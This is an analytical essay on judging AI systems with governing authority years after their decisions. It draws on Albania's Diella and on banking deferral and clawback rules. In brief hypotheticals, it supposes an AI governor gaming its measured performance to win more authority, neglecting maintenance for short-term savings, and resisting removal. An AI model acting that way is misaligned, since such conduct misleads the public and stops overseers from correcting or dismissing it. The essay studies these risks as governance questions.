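# Deferred evaluation and clawbacks for AI systems with governing authority

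## What it means to judge an AI governor years later

Deferred evaluation means waiting to judge a decision until its effects have had time to show. It often comes with a clawback, a rule that lets someone take back what the decision-maker gained if the decision is later judged to be bad. The standard example is banking, where regulators after the 2008 financial crisis made banks hold back part of their senior staff's bonuses for years and reclaim some of the money if the business behind it went wrong.

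A government could treat AI systems with public power in the same way. It would let a system make a decision now, judge the decision by its results some years later, and then widen the system's authority, leave it unchanged or take it away. Many bad public decisions look good for the first few years, and a judge who waits is less likely to be misled by them. It is much less clear whether the wait would make the system itself less prone to short-termism, which means choosing early, visible gains that lead to larger losses later. The wait might only delay the handover of authority until the handover no longer did anyone any good.

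An *AI governor* is an AI system whose decisions in some area of public authority take effect without a human deciding each one, whatever the system is called. For example, a program that picks the winning bid for a road contract is a governor. If it only ranks the bids and a civil servant chooses among them, it is an adviser, even if the government calls it a minister.

### Diella, and how near the present is to an AI governor

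Albania has the best-known candidate for an AI governor. On 11 September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, an AI assistant, would be his minister for public procurement. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (Akin Gump, 2025) described the job as assessing every tender submission independently, to keep corruption out. A system whose assessments decided who got public money would fully qualify as an AI governor. But in its first address to parliament a week later, Diella's avatar described a more modest role, saying it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025).

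Fourteen months on, there is no public evidence that Diella has decided any tender. Its daily work is on e-Albania, the state's online portal, where it began as a chatbot in January 2025. Citizens now type or speak a request in ordinary language, and the system finds the right service, opens it and helps prepare the document. It handles about 20,000 interactions a day, according to a video message in the avatar's voice reported in 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. This is the government's own figure, and it measures clerical help.

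Procurement has moved much more slowly. A year after the appointment, Reida Kashta, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that its team had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, a wire report in the Uruguayan daily El País, includes her remarks and adds that prosecutors are investigating rigged tenders at the state agency that built Diella. Nothing so far suggests that anyone used Diella to rig them.

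On 17 November 2026 Rama attended the launch of a new model of centralised procurement, according to Vizion Plus's *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that work on the system is only now beginning and that AI is to analyse risk and prepare documentation. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella on a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as promising that the process would be "manually auditable", so that losing bidders could check every page by hand. This is quite different from what was originally announced. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told the German broadcaster DW that Diella was more a political distraction than a technological milestone, and the record so far gives his view some support.

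Thirty-nine opposition deputies challenged two presidential decrees that made Albania's prime minister responsible for setting up and running Diella, the virtual minister. The Constitutional Court dismissed the challenge on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. The court described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, according to 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). It held that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that responsibility stays with the official who holds that power. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds a requirement relevant to any scheme of withdrawal, that institutions must be able to suspend the system if there is a risk that someone has manipulated or compromised its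 data.

The court did not rule on the merits, though. It held that the decrees addressed one person and laid down no general rules, and that the deputies had no standing to bring a dispute over powers. Its remarks on AI in government are therefore weaker legal authority than a ruling on an actual AI decision would be. Two judges dissented and wanted the case heard in full, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility.

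Rama similarly told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that every decision with public effect must have a legal mandate, a human institution and a name behind it, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Yet El País notes that nobody ever designated a particular person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. If the Albanian position holds, some official will always be the legal author of a decision, so an AI could not formally govern. But this does little to prevent an AI from governing in practice, since an official can sign whatever the system recommends.

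### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

Discussions of advanced AI distinguish two things that a government might give away. One is a *decision handoff*, which means letting AI systems make decisions autonomously, either formally or in practice. If an official signs every decision but has overruled the system only twice in three years, and regretted it both times, the system is making the decisions in practice.

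A *trust handoff* means putting AI systems in a position where they could do grave harm, or refuse removal, if they chose to. Trust handoffs and decision handoffs can happen separately. If an AI awarded every school-meals contract in a country, but a ministry kept the power and the staff to switch it off within hours, that would be a large decision handoff but a small trust handoff. If an AI wrote the control software for a power grid, in code too long for any engineer to check, while humans went on making all the policy, that would be a large trust handoff with hardly any decisions handed over.

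Both come in degrees, and critics of the vocabulary think this erases the distinction. The employees of almost any company could wreck it if they all decided to, yet few people would say the shareholders had "handed off trust". The objection has some force against setting an exact date for the change. It has less force against the fairly concrete question of whether humans can still remove the system on the day they deliver a deferred judgment.

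If they can't, the verdict is only an opinion. A council that finds in the eighth year that its AI has governed badly needs the legal power to dismiss it, but it also needs people who know how to do the work, equipment that obeys them, and a system that doesn't resist. Deferral thus presupposes that the trust handoff has stayed within limits for the whole of the wait. It is a way of governing decision handoff, and it offers no remedy once trust handoff has gone too far. (Some of those who use the distinction expect leaders to get both wrong, handing over trust too early and decisions too late.)

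An AI governor that can be removed still needs to be judged, because a completely obedient AI can govern badly. It might report honestly and step down as soon as anyone asked, yet give next year's budget far more weight than the next generation's. Interviews and safety tests might not reveal this, so the obvious place to look is the results of the system's decisions.

### Why good early results are not enough

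The natural way to decide how much authority an AI should have is to give it a little and see how it does. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be wiser, cleverer and faster than people. But it would hand over big-picture planning only after AIs have made good lower-stakes decisions, such as in running a company, and it calls for a period of consultation before any full handoff. It also accepts that a full handoff means giving AIs control over the legal system. After that, no independent court could enforce a later judgment against them, so they have to be tested adequately before the handoff.

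Testing of this kind is subject to Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." If a government extends an AI's authority whenever its measured performance is good, an AI seeking more authority has an incentive to raise its measured performance, whether or not its actual performance improves.

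Selection based on short-term results can favor systems that neglect the future, even if none of them is trying to be selected. Suppose a government tries ten systems in ten regions and after three years keeps the one with the best accounts. If some of the ten happened to neglect the future, the winner is more likely to be one of them.

Even if nobody games an early measure, it can miss harm that hasn't happened yet. Waiting gives that harm time to appear, but it helps less with gaming, because a system that can make a three-year record look better than it is may learn to do the same with a ten-year record.

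Suppose an AI runs a region's water system. It sets the pressure in the mains, schedules repairs and divides the budget without an official approving each step. The regional council appointed it and can dismiss it. Replacing old pipes costs €20 million a year. The AI could cut that to €10 million, and for some years the only visible result would be better accounts, because most pipes that miss their replacement date don't burst the same year.

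Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a major failure costs €300 million. With full maintenance, the chance of one is 2% a year. After the cut, it stays at 2% for three years and then climbs by two percentage points a year, reaching 4% in the fourth year and 16% in the tenth.

| End of year | Total saved by the cut | Expected cost of the extra failures | Chance of no major failure so far, full maintenance | Chance of no major failure so far, after the cut |
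|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €30m | €0 | 94% | 94% |
| 5 | €50m | €18m | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | €80m | €90m | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | €100m | €168m | 82% | 45% |

After three years, two systems may be equally likely to have a clean record, but the one that cut spending is €30 million better off, so a council judging them then would promote the wrong one. After five years, the cut still looks worthwhile, even to an analyst who knows the true risks but counts only the failures expected by then. The expected damage does not exceed the saving until the eighth year.

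However, expected damage is an average over many hypothetical regions, and the council has only one. After ten years, the careless system still has a 45% chance of a clean record, and the careful one has an 18% chance of having had a major failure through bad luck. Judging late is therefore better than judging early here, but the evidence is still noisy.

### Deferral, clawback and the proposal

Bankers' pay already has a vocabulary for rewards that depend on later events, and it carries over with small changes:

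- *Deferral* is holding back a reward, here a further grant of authority, until a set time has passed.
- *Vesting* is the point at which a held-back reward becomes the holder's own.
- *Malus* is cancelling all or part of a reward before it has vested.
- *Clawback* is taking back a reward after it has vested or after payment.
- The *look-back period* is how far back a judge may reach when deciding on malus or clawback.

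Under the proposal, an AI governor makes a decision now, and someone formally judges that decision years later. Whether the AI keeps its authority or gains more depends on this *deferred verdict*.

In the water example, the council might let the AI run the pipes immediately and promise it a deferred reward, control of the sewers in the eighth year, if the pipes have held up. If an inspection in the fifth year finds a backlog of rotten mains and the council cancels the promise, that is malus. If all seems well, the reward vests in the eighth year. If a trunk main then bursts in the tenth year and an inquiry traces it to replacements that the AI cancelled in its second year, the council could take back control of the sewers, which is clawback. It could do so only if the look-back period were at least eight years, long enough to reach the AI's decision.

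An AI governor does not own its authority the way a banker owns a bonus. On the Albanian court's reasoning, the authority never leaves the official. Vesting can therefore mean at most that the council has stopped treating the grant as provisional and needs fresh grounds to end it. It is also unclear what a system with no salary or career would suffer by losing authority, so a threat that worked on bankers may have no effect on software.

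Nobody appears to have published a worked-out scheme of this kind for AI systems with public power. Bentham's Bulldog comes fairly close by demanding a record of good low-stakes decisions, but that condition doesn't specify how long the record should run or what happens if a decision that looked good turns out badly. The case for or against years-long evaluation therefore has to draw on neighbouring fields: bankers' bonuses, politicians who answer to voters for slow-moving harms, the economics of delayed rewards, and experiments with AI systems whose training depends on consequences that arrive late.

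## How deferred bonuses and clawbacks work in banking

Bankers' pay, which has been subject to clawback in Britain since 2015, is the closest thing to a trial of the water council's deal with its AI.

### Early profits and late losses

A bank can book the profit on a loan long before anyone knows whether the borrower will repay. Suppose a lending team arranges £500 million of property loans in 2005. The bank records £10 million in fees that year and pays the team £1 million of that in bonuses. If the borrowers default in 2008, the bank loses money but the team keeps its bonuses. The team has profited from loans that a careful lender would have refused, much as the water system looks good for years after it stops replacing pipes.

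The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators from the main economies, issued principles on bankers' pay in April 2009 and detailed standards that September. In the standards, *FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), it called pay at large institutions "one factor among many" that had contributed to the crisis. It wanted pay reform to be part of a wider programme of stronger capital and liquidity rules, rather than relying on deferral alone to make banks safe.

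The standards cover senior executives and anyone else whose actions materially affect a bank's risk. The board suggested that banks defer 40% to 60% of these people's variable pay, and more than 60% for the most senior. The wait should be at least three years, and it should fit the nature of the business and its risks. More than half of variable pay should come in shares or something similar, so that its value falls if the bank does badly. If the bank or the business line loses money during the wait, the bank should cut whatever has not yet vested. (The board called this clawing back, though it is what regulators now call malus.)

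The board also told banks to make staff promise not to hedge. A banker who could insure a deferred bonus would have little reason to worry about losing it.

Large American banks took up deferral quickly. The Federal Reserve's *Incentive Compensation Practices* (2011) found that they were already deferring, on average, more than 60% of senior executives' incentive pay. This was a real change in how banks paid people, but it isn't evidence that those executives took fewer risks.

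### One British bonus from award to clawback

The British rules come mainly from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. They apply to *material risk takers*, the employees whose work materially affects a bank's risk. Small banks are exempt from the deferral and clawback rules. At larger banks, deferral is compulsory for risk takers who earn more than £660,000 in total or receive more than 33% of their total pay as variable pay, which mostly means bonuses.

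Suppose the head of commercial lending at a large bank earns a salary of £800,000. She holds one of the senior management functions, the top jobs that the PRA oversees most closely. In March 2027 the bank awards her a £1 million bonus for her work in 2026.

The bank must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of the banker's £1 million bonus (£264,000) and 60% of the remaining £340,000 (£204,000). In total, £468,000 is deferred and £532,000 is available immediately. At least half of the whole bonus must be in shares or similar instruments, but the bank can put most of the shares into the deferred part. It could give her £500,000 in cash and £32,000 in shares now, and defer £468,000 in shares. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's guidance to banks, *Remuneration* (2025), she would normally have to hold the £32,000 of shares for a year before selling them.

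The deferral must last at least four years, and the shares can vest no faster than in equal instalments. On the fastest schedule, she receives £117,000 of shares each March from 2028 to 2031, ignoring changes in the share price. If the bank's share price halves, so does the value of her unvested shares. This part of the penalty requires no investigation or verdict. A regional water authority has no share price, so an AI governing one would face only the part that depends on a judge.

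Suppose that in November 2029 the bank's auditors find that she waived checks on the collateral for loans she approved in 2026. Two instalments have vested, and the two that remain are together worth £234,000. The PRA expects the bank to freeze vesting while it investigates, so the bank holds back the instalment due in March 2030. If the investigation goes against her, the bank can cancel some or all of the £234,000, which is known as malus.

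The PRA's grounds for malus are fairly wide, including misbehaviour or material error by the employee, a material failure of risk management, and a material downturn in the results of the bank or the business unit. A banker could therefore lose unvested shares because her division had a very bad year, even if nobody thought she had done anything wrong.

Suppose instead that the problem is discovered only in 2033. The whole bonus has vested, and she may have left the bank. The bank can still use clawback, because the look-back period lasts at least seven years from the award, to March 2034. If there is reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error, or if the bank or her unit has suffered a material failure of risk management, the bank must make "all reasonable efforts" to recover an appropriate amount. For a risk-management failure, it must consider how close she was to the failure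 and how much responsibility she had. The bank at least has a definite sum to ask for, whereas a government reclaiming authority from an AI system would have to decide what giving it back meant.

Poor results are not a ground for clawback. The PRA first proposed including them but dropped the idea, according to Doyle Clayton's *Bonus Clawbacks* (2014). A banker who made sensible loans just before an unforeseeable recession can therefore lose unvested bonuses but keep those that have vested. Regulators evidently accepted that bad luck could reduce a bonus that was still conditional, but wanted something closer to fault before taking back money the banker already owned.

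If an investigation that might lead to clawback has begun, the bank can extend the look-back period to at least ten years, which in her case means March 2037, as long as it tells her within the first seven. Among larger banks' risk takers, this applies only to people with senior management functions. CMS Law-Now (2015) traces the extension to changes for performance years starting in 2016. Without the extension, a banker would have a good reason to drag out an investigation until the seventh year was over.

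A more common way to escape malus is to move to another bank, because new employers often compensate recruits for the deferred pay they give up. The PRA therefore requires the new contract to let the employer reduce or recover that compensation. The old bank determines how much it would have cut if the banker had stayed. It can base a cut on misconduct, error or failed risk management, but not on poor results.

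Under the guidance, banks should also consider cutting the pay of managers who did not make the bad decision themselves but knew about the problem, or should have known, and did too little. Since October 2025, the rules have explicitly required criteria for holding people responsible because of their role or seniority. A government that applied the same idea to AI governors might respond to a bad deferred verdict by penalizing the officials who supervised the system, as well as the system itself.

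### What Britain changed in October 2025

The four-year wait is new. Until 15 October 2025, the best-paid senior managers had to wait seven years for the last of their bonus, and the first deferred instalment could not vest until three years after the award. Banks then made them hold the shares for another six to twelve months. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) therefore described the change as a cut from eight years to four, with part-payment from the first year. (The FCA is the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers and markets.)

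The amount deferred also fell. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2025) amendments show that banks previously held back 60% of the entire bonus when it was £500,000 or more. For a £1 million bonus, that was £600,000, compared with £468,000 now. The table shows how much of a £1 million bonus a bank could still cancel, assuming it pays as fast as the rules allow and the share price stays flat.

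| Years since the award | Unvested under the old rules | Unvested under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| 1 | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| 2 | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| 3 | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| 4 | £360,000 | £0 |
| 5 | £240,000 | £0 |
| 6 | £120,000 | £0 |
| 7 | £0 | £0 |

Under the old rules, malus and the ordinary clawback period both ended after seven years. Now malus ends three years before the ordinary clawback period. During those three years the bank no longer holds any of this bonus, so it can only recover it from the banker.

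In the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025), the policy statement accompanying the rules, the regulators said they wanted British banks to compete better for staff, since most other countries have shorter deferral periods. The usual range in the European Union is three to five years, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Bankers' Bonuses*. The regulators also said a single period for everyone is simpler.

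The PRA chose a four-year deferral period partly because of data on how long it takes to discover that a bank's decision has turned out badly. In recent years, about 70% of adverse outcomes came to light within four years, and fewer than half within three. These figures contradicted one consultation respondent's argument for three years, which was that most problems surface by then. Economists Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp have a formal model of how long the deferral should be, but the regulators seem to have relied on their own records.

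The 70% is a share of outcomes, not of money lost. If the problems that take six years to surface are also the most expensive, four years may catch 70% of the cases but much less of the damage. The figure also describes "recent years", which did not include a banking crisis on the scale of 2008. I would treat it as reasonable evidence about ordinary misjudgements and much weaker evidence about the rare disasters that led to deferral.

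The regulators accept that a shorter deferral period makes problems more likely to emerge after a bonus has vested. They rely partly on freezing vesting during investigations and partly on a bank's freedom to cut other unvested bonuses, even those for later years in which the banker did nothing wrong. The power to cut other bonuses helps when the banker is still at the bank and earning them, but the reform also reduces the amount available to cut. If the head of lending received £1 million every year, she would eventually have £3 million unvested just after each award under the old rules, compared with £1.17 million under the new ones. Once she retires, the unvested amount falls to zero within four years.

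Most of the clawback periods survived. These are the minimums now:

| Risk taker at a larger bank | Deferral | Clawback, counted from the award |
|---|---|---|
| Senior manager above the pay threshold | 4 years | 7 years, extendable to at least 10 |
| Other risk taker above the threshold | 4 years | 7 years |
| Risk taker below the threshold | None | 5 years for any deferred part, 1 year for the rest |

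The threshold itself moved, though, and the rules for some people just below it became much looser. For a risk taker paid £600,000, including a £180,000 bonus, the bank previously had to defer at least 40% of the bonus and keep all of it open to clawback for seven years. It can now pay the whole bonus immediately and give up the right to reclaim it after one year.

The reform also lets banks apply the new deferral terms to unvested bonuses from earlier years, and Stephenson Harwood expected some very large releases as a result. A senior manager whose award from early 2021 was due to finish vesting in 2028 could have received the rest in October 2025, because four years had already passed. The money would have been released because the regulators had shortened the wait, not because anyone had judged the manager's work in 2020 favourably. A government that promised to judge an AI governor after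 ten years could likewise shorten the wait in the fifth year, and it would be under pressure to do so if neighbouring countries were moving faster.

### The American rules

The United States has a strict clawback rule for accounting errors and no finished rule on risky pay in banks.

The accounting rule is Rule 10D-1 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. The SEC adopted it in October 2022, and the stock exchanges' matching standards took effect a year later. With only narrow exceptions, a listed company that has to restate its accounts because of a material error must recover any incentive pay that its executives received over the previous three financial years and would not have received under the correct figures.

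Suppose a chief executive receives a $1 million bonus because her company reported a profit of $100 million. The company later corrects the profit to $90 million, on which the bonus would have been $800,000. The rule requires the company to recover $200,000 from her, even if she had nothing to do with the error. If the accounts were accurate but the company had made bad loans, the rule would not require it to recover anything.

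When both sets of rules were still proposals, National Law Review's *UK PRA Clawbacks* noted that British clawback covers more kinds of failure and lets the bank weigh responsibility, whereas the American version covers only accounting restatements and leaves almost no discretion. The American rule is much easier to apply, since restatements are public and the sum owed is mostly arithmetic. But it misses decisions that do enormous harm without making any past accounts wrong. In the water example, the AI's €10 million saving would have been genuine, so there would have been nothing to restate.

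Rule 10D-1 remains in force, but on 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed changes that could reduce what many public companies must disclose about executive pay (Haynes Boone, *SEC Proposes Revisions to Executive Compensation Disclosures*, 2026). The existing requirements include information about clawbacks (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Nears Proposal to Scale Back Executive Compensation Disclosures*). If companies publish less of this information, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether boards enforce the rule.

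In section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told six federal agencies to write a joint rule against incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial institutions, either because it is excessive or because it could lead to material losses (Troutman Pepper, 2024). The rule would cover institutions with at least $1 billion in assets.

Four of the six agencies proposed a version of the rule in 2024, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them. On 3 March 2025 the FDIC (2025), which insures bank deposits, withdrew its staff's authority to publish the proposal. The proposal had never appeared in the Federal Register, according to Orrick (2025). *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025) reports that the rule had moved to the government's long-term agenda by September 2025, and no final rule has followed. American banks do defer pay, as the Federal Reserve's 2011 review found, but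 under supervisory guidance and their own policies.

### How bankers and managers responded

It is hard to show that deferral made bankers more careful. Regulators introduced it alongside higher capital requirements and closer supervision, so any of the three could have caused a fall in risk-taking after 2009. The rules also applied to most large banks at about the same time, which leaves few similar banks without deferral for comparison.

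Contrary to what regulators intended, one response to deferral has been to put more of total pay into fixed salaries. The PRA acknowledges this trend among British banks and hopes that shorter deferral will help reverse it. When a decision turns out badly, a bank can cut a bonus but not last year's salary. If bankers dislike waiting and banks respond by raising salaries, a stricter deferral rule can therefore leave less pay at risk. Deferral was probably not the only cause, because Britain also capped bonuses until 2023, and a cap pushes pay towards salaries too.

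No good public count exists of how often banks use clawback. The Financial Stability Board asked banks to publish the amount of deferred pay they cut each year, but that figure mainly captures malus and can miss money recovered after vesting. The best-known American case suggests why banks might prefer malus. Wells Fargo's board acted only after a national scandal, when the bank admitted in 2016 that staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. The board first cancelled about $41 million of unvested shares that it still held for the chief executive, John Stumpf. In April 2017 it reclaimed about $28 million more that it had already paid him.

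The rare use of clawbacks doesn't show whether they work, because it could mean that the threat deters misconduct or that boards are reluctant to take former colleagues to court.

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of threatening people's bonuses from everything else that changed after 2008. Qun Harris, Analise Mercieca, Emma Soane and Misa Tanaka ran one for a 2018 Bank of England working paper. Participants chose between investments of different risk under different bonus schemes, including an ordinary bonus that rose with returns, a capped bonus and a bonus they could lose if things went badly. Both the cap and the threat of loss led people to take less risk, but the effect weakened when the bonus also depended on hitting a performance target.

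People who need to reach a target have a reason to gamble if the safe choice would leave them short, and a penalty for failure does little to deter them if they expect to get nothing anyway. The water council would create the same problem if it promised the AI control of the sewers only if savings passed a set level. But the experiment tested the threat of losing a bonus over a short session, so it is weak evidence about a seven-year wait.

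The evidence from real companies is about clawback for accounting errors. Many American firms adopted it voluntarily before the SEC made it compulsory, so researchers could compare them with similar firms that had not. Lilian Chan, Kevin Chen, Tai-Yuan Chen and Yangxin Yu found in 2012 that firms with clawback later restated their accounts less often, which is what the policy was meant to achieve.

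Managers can inflate profits through the accounts, for instance by assuming that too few customers will fail to pay, or by changing the business itself, for instance by cutting research or offering discounts that pull next year's sales into this year. In a 2015 study in *The Accounting Review*, the same four researchers found that firms with clawbacks manipulated their accounts less but their operations more, and that total manipulation did not fall.

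This makes sense because restatements triggered the clawback. An over-optimistic estimate can lead to a restatement, which forces the manager to repay the bonus, but cancelling a research project does not, because the accounts correctly show that the company spent less. The managers had moved to a kind of short-termism that the policy did not cover and that may do more harm, since a company can correct its accounts more easily than it can recover years of lost research.

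Firms that chose to adopt clawback may have differed from the others in ways not captured in the comparison. British clawback also applies to more than accounting errors, so it might cover some of the behaviour that managers switched to. But a bank would still have to show misbehaviour, material error or a failure of risk management, and a manager who trims a research budget can usually give a respectable reason for doing so.

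The researchers also found that the firms' profits and share prices improved at first after they adopted clawbacks, but that the improvement reversed after about three years. A board that reviewed the policy in its second year would have seen fewer restatements and better results, and would probably have concluded that its managers had become more careful.

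## How long to wait before judging

A board that waited twenty years to review its clawback policy would have seen the reversal, but most of the managers would have left by then. Economists have worked out fairly exactly how long to wait before judging a banker. In the simplest case, the best date depends only on how much the banker dislikes waiting, not on how often banks fail.

### The best date for a bonus

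*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models a bank whose shareholders hire a manager to oversee its risks. The manager decides once, at the start, how much care to take. Care takes effort, but it makes the bank less likely to fail at every later date. The shareholders can't see how much care she takes, only whether the bank has failed, so the cheapest way to motivate her is a bonus that she receives on a set date if the bank hasn't failed by then.

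If the date is too early, the bonus does little good. Nearly every bank survives its first six months, so a careless manager would collect almost as often as a careful one. Let S(t|a) be the probability that the bank survives to date t when the manager takes care a. *Informativeness*, which measures how strongly the record up to that date separates careful from careless conduct, is

I(t|a) = ∂ log S(t|a) / ∂a

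This is roughly the percentage by which a little more care raises the chance of surviving to date t. It starts at zero and grows the longer the shareholders wait.

Waiting is expensive because the manager is more impatient than the shareholders. They discount future money at the market rate, r, and she discounts it at a higher rate, r + Δr. If Δr is 10% a year, a bonus due in five years costs the shareholders about 1.65 times what it is worth to her today.

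She takes the intended care only if the bonus, at its value to her today, multiplied by informativeness equals the cost to her of a little more care, c′(a). A record that is twice as informative therefore halves the bonus she needs. The cost to the shareholders is

c′(a) × e^(Δr·t) / I(t|a)

As t grows, the top of the fraction rises because of her impatience and the bottom rises because the evidence improves. It pays to keep waiting as long as the bottom is growing faster, so the best date is the one at which

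d log I / dt = Δr

This rule holds when the bonus that motivates the manager is already generous enough to keep her from leaving for the best job she could get elsewhere.

The simplest case is a constant failure rate. Suppose that with care a the bank lasts a years on average, so that S = e^(−t/a). Informativeness, I, then grows in proportion to time. (Hoffmann and colleagues write it as t/a. Differentiating log S gives t/a², but the extra factor of 1/a doesn't change the best date.) The growth rate of I is 1/t, so the best date is 1/Δr. That is four years for a manager whose extra impatience is 25% a year, and ten years for one whose extra impatience is 10%.

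The best date does not depend on the bank's average life, so for two equally impatient managers it is the same whether the bank fails once in 20 years or once in 200. Britain's four-year deferral would suit a manager with an extra impatience of 25%, though the regulators apparently did not arrive at it this way.

The formula also gives the cost of choosing the wrong date. The table shows what shareholders then pay for the same amount of care, as a multiple of what they would pay at the best date.

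| Bonus date | Extra impatience of 25% a year | Extra impatience of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 4 years | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 7 years | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 years | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 20 years | 10.9 | 1.4 |

With the more patient manager, any date between seven and fourteen years costs at most 7% more than the ideal, so a regulator who knew roughly how patient bankers were could get the date roughly right. But a 20-year rule, which adds only moderately to the cost of motivating the more patient manager, makes the less patient one almost eleven times as expensive to motivate, and regulators can't easily tell the two apart.

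### Why a very long wait backfires

A longer wait may not make a manager more careful. It would if the rest of her contract stayed the same and she did not mind waiting, but shareholders write the contract and can change it when the rules change. In slides from 2019, Hoffmann and colleagues describe this as a case of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people's behaviour under old rules is a poor guide to their behaviour under new ones.

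Shareholders in the model want too little care because taxpayers bear part of the cost if the bank fails. A deferral rule doesn't change that motive. It works like a tax on the contract, and its effect depends on whether the tax falls more heavily on careful or careless management.

A very long required wait raises the cost of careful management more than that of less careful management, because more care requires a bigger bonus and a bigger bonus costs more to defer. If a 20-year rule makes all care eleven times as expensive, shareholders will pay for less of it. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that as the required wait grows without limit, the manager's care falls to zero, whatever her outside option and however quickly evidence arrives.

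A modest extension is more promising, especially if rival employers are competing for the manager. Competition then fixes how much the bank's package must be worth to her, so the bank can get more care only by paying later, on better evidence. Banks that want more careful management therefore already pay bonuses later. A rule that forbids early bonuses penalises careless management, and the bank responds by asking for more care.

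Without such competition, the effect of a longer wait depends on how evidence arrives. In the family of cases that Hoffmann and colleagues work through, waiting slightly longer increases care if each extra year of survival is more informative than the last, and reduces it if each is less informative. If the failure rate is constant, waiting slightly longer has no effect on care, and waiting much longer reduces it.

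Competition for managers also lets the bank get around the rule. Suppose the bank must offer a package worth €1 million to keep its manager, and a bonus of that value paid in the third year produces the care it wants. A regulator then requires the bank to wait five years. Survival to the fifth year is better evidence of care, so with a constant failure rate a bonus worth €600,000 would produce the same care. But the manager would leave if the bank offered only €600,000, and the bank can make up the difference with €400,000 of salary, which she keeps even if the bank fails.

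If the wait is extended only slightly, the bank does better to keep all pay as bonus and ask for more care. Beyond a certain length, it starts to replace bonus with salary. The move towards fixed pay at British banks fits this prediction. Requiring clawback of bonuses would not help, because bonuses in the model already depend on the bank's survival. Extending clawback to salaries would help, because the bank would have no unconditional pay left to offer.

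In this simple model, the manager makes a single choice, and the bank either fails or carries on as before. In *The economics of deferral and clawback requirements* (2019), a discussion of an early version, Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden objected that the model leaves out deliberate risk-taking, the behaviour that worries regulators most. He also pointed out that only the manager may know how impatient she is. Hoffmann and colleagues partly concede the second point, concluding that a single rule for traders, managers and chief executives would backfire for at least some of them.

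### What an AI has instead of impatience

For an AI governor, the counterpart of salary is authority that it receives at the start and keeps regardless of the verdict. Suppose a law forbids the water council from expanding its AI's authority until a verdict in the tenth year. The council was planning to give the AI control of the sewers in the fifth year and doesn't want to wait until the tenth for the savings. It could instead include the sewers in the original appointment, before the AI has any record. The law would then have brought the handover forward by five years. It would also have weakened any incentive the AI had, because a good verdict would no longer bring it anything.

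One remedy, modeled on salary clawbacks, is to make both the original grant of authority and any later grant depend on the verdict. The law would also have to cover systems that make decisions in practice but not formally, or the council could avoid it by calling the AI an adviser.

A bank pays its manager a salary to stop them leaving, but the council wouldn't have that reason, because an AI can't resign and run another region's pipes. An AI without an outside option falls into the less promising half of the model, where modestly extending the wait has no reliable benefit. The banking model arguably fits the AI's supplier better, because the company can sell to other customers, may be short of cash, and would rather have the revenue from a wider contract now than in ten years.

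The bigger difficulty is Δr itself. In *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (2015), which used an earlier version of the model, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp explained that employees are more impatient than banks because they may need the money sooner and can't borrow freely against a bonus they might lose. Software has no personal expenses to meet. Von Thadden asked what would happen if Δr were zero, and answered that the timing of the bonus would no longer matter for incentives. In the published paper, Hoffmann and colleagues add that without impatience or an aversion to risk, waiting until the end of time would always be at least as good as stopping earlier. As Δr shrinks towards zero, 1/Δr grows without limit.

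A ten-year wait for an AI therefore needs a different justification. The AI may be replaced before the verdict. If its operator replaces models at a steady rate of 30% a year, a reward promised for the tenth year has only a 5% chance of reaching the system that earned it.

This resembles impatience but differs in the model because the council doesn't have to keep a promise to a retired system, so the delay also makes it less likely that the council will have to deliver the reward. A bank in that position could offer twenty times the bonus at the same expected cost. A council whose reward is control of the sewer network can't multiply it that way, because the authority it can give is limited. If replacement is likely, a distant reward may therefore be too small to matter even to a perfectly patient system.

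Δr could instead reflect the harm to the public from withholding authority from a system that deserves it. If that harm grew at 10% a year, the same arithmetic would give a ten-year wait. But Δr would then describe the public's interests rather than the agent's, and officials would have to estimate it. A government in a hurry could justify almost any wait, however short, by choosing a high enough figure.

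### Politicians who face voters later

Elected politicians are closer to AI governors than bankers are, because they stand to keep or lose authority. Countries that choose longer terms usually differ in other ways from countries that choose shorter ones, which makes the effect of term length hard to isolate. In Argentina, however, a lottery twice decided how long individual politicians would serve.

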